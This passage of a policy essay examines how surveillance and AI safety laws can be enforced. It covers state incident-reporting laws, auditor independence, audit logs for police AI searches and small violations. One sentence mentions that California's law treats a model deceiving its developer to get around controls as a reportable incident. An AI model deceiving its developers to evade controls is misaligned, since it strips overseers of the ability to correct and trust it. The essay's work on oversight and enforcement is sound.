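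Limits on government searches can also apply to the organisation that receives providers' reports. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), the federal appeals court in Denver held that the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children was a government body or agent, and had carried out a search by opening an email and attachments that the provider had not viewed. A government AI office that received a flagged account and read the rest of the user's chats could face the same objection.

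Much of this difficulty disappears when a company reports on its own model. A developer that tests whether its model will help make a pathogen isn't reading anyone's messages, so legislators can require the test as well as the report. State AI safety laws mostly take this approach.

### What the state AI safety laws can check

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish a safety framework and report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. It protects employees who report serious dangers. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer breaks its own framework.

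New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report an incident. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that. Illinois's SB 315 is similar and takes effect the same day, but from 2028 it also requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year. Morrison Foerster noted when the governor signed it that this was the first such requirement in any state.

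New York gives developers a fifth as long as California does to report an incident, but the deadline matters less than what counts as an incident and who would know about it. Under California's SB 53, the theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or injury. A thief could therefore hold a copy of a dangerous model for months before the developer had to tell the state, which is when a warning would be most useful. The law does cover a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. But the deadline runs only from when the company discovers an incident, and the state has no inspectors to find one first.

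Whistleblowers partly fill that gap, and the Illinois auditors should too. An auditor can check a company's test records against its framework, much as New York's inspector checked the police department's searches against its rules. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, the same arrangement that critics attacked in Anthropic's draft bill. The fines are also small relative to developers' revenue. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold, and the largest developers earn many times that threshold. Companies would find it harder to treat the Hawley–Blumenthal bill's penalty of $1 million a day as a cost of doing business.

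### Logs, copies and small violations

AI makes one part of enforcement, keeping a record of surveillance, much easier than it was in 1968. An agent listening on headphones left no trace unless he switched on the recorder, but software on a central server can record every query, who made it and when. In June 2026 an audit of San Francisco's licence plate readers, supplied by Flock, found that federal agencies had "improperly" searched the data (Neely, Fahmy and Rivano Barros, 2026, *Feds ‘improperly’ accessed S.F. license-plate surveillance data, audit finds*). *SFPD audit shows Flock cameras accessed on behalf of federal, out-of-state agencies* (Bradley, 2026) reports that some of the queries were made on behalf of agencies outside California, and state law restricts sharing data with them.

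Logs help only if they identify people and somebody reads them. Officers in New Orleans used their personal phones, and Wollenweber told Stanley that users of Project NOLA's system shared passwords and accounts, so even a complete log couldn't have shown who ran a search. The reason an officer enters in a log may also be false.

Anyone can download a model with published weights and run it on their own computer. No central server is involved, so there is no record that a company could report or a court could demand, and investigators would have to find the computer first. The law is also harder to enforce abroad, because American prosecutors can charge a foreign user or seller but often can't arrest one. That is why the stalkerware investigators picked pcTattletale's American owner.

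Small violations are hard to punish for a different reason. One skipped review may harm nobody, and no prosecutor will spend months on it, but a few thousand skipped reviews make the rule meaningless. The Wiretap Act addressed small private harms by setting fixed damages. Those damages can't help people who never learn that police searched for them, so for government searches someone has to count the violations in bulk.

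To be checkable, a rule that lets police use an AI tool with a judge's approval would therefore need at least three provisions. It should define "use" to include asking someone else to run the search, which would have covered New Orleans, San Francisco and the fire marshal. It should require the software to refuse to run without an order number and to record the officer, the query, the model version and the full results in a log that the police can't edit. It should also require the court to send its list of orders to an outside auditor, who compares it with the log. If the log shows 1,000 searches and the court issued 940 orders, police would have to explain the other 60 searches.

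Anyone police arrest after a search should be told about it, whether or not prosecutors plan to use the match, as the House's Facial Recognition Act would require. If the yearly report is late, the authority to run new searches should lapse until it arrives, so that enforcement doesn't depend on someone in Congress or a state legislature noticing the delay.

The log still won't show searches that officers run on a private phone or an open model. To find those, the auditor would have to pick closed cases at random and ask the detectives how they first got the suspect's name.
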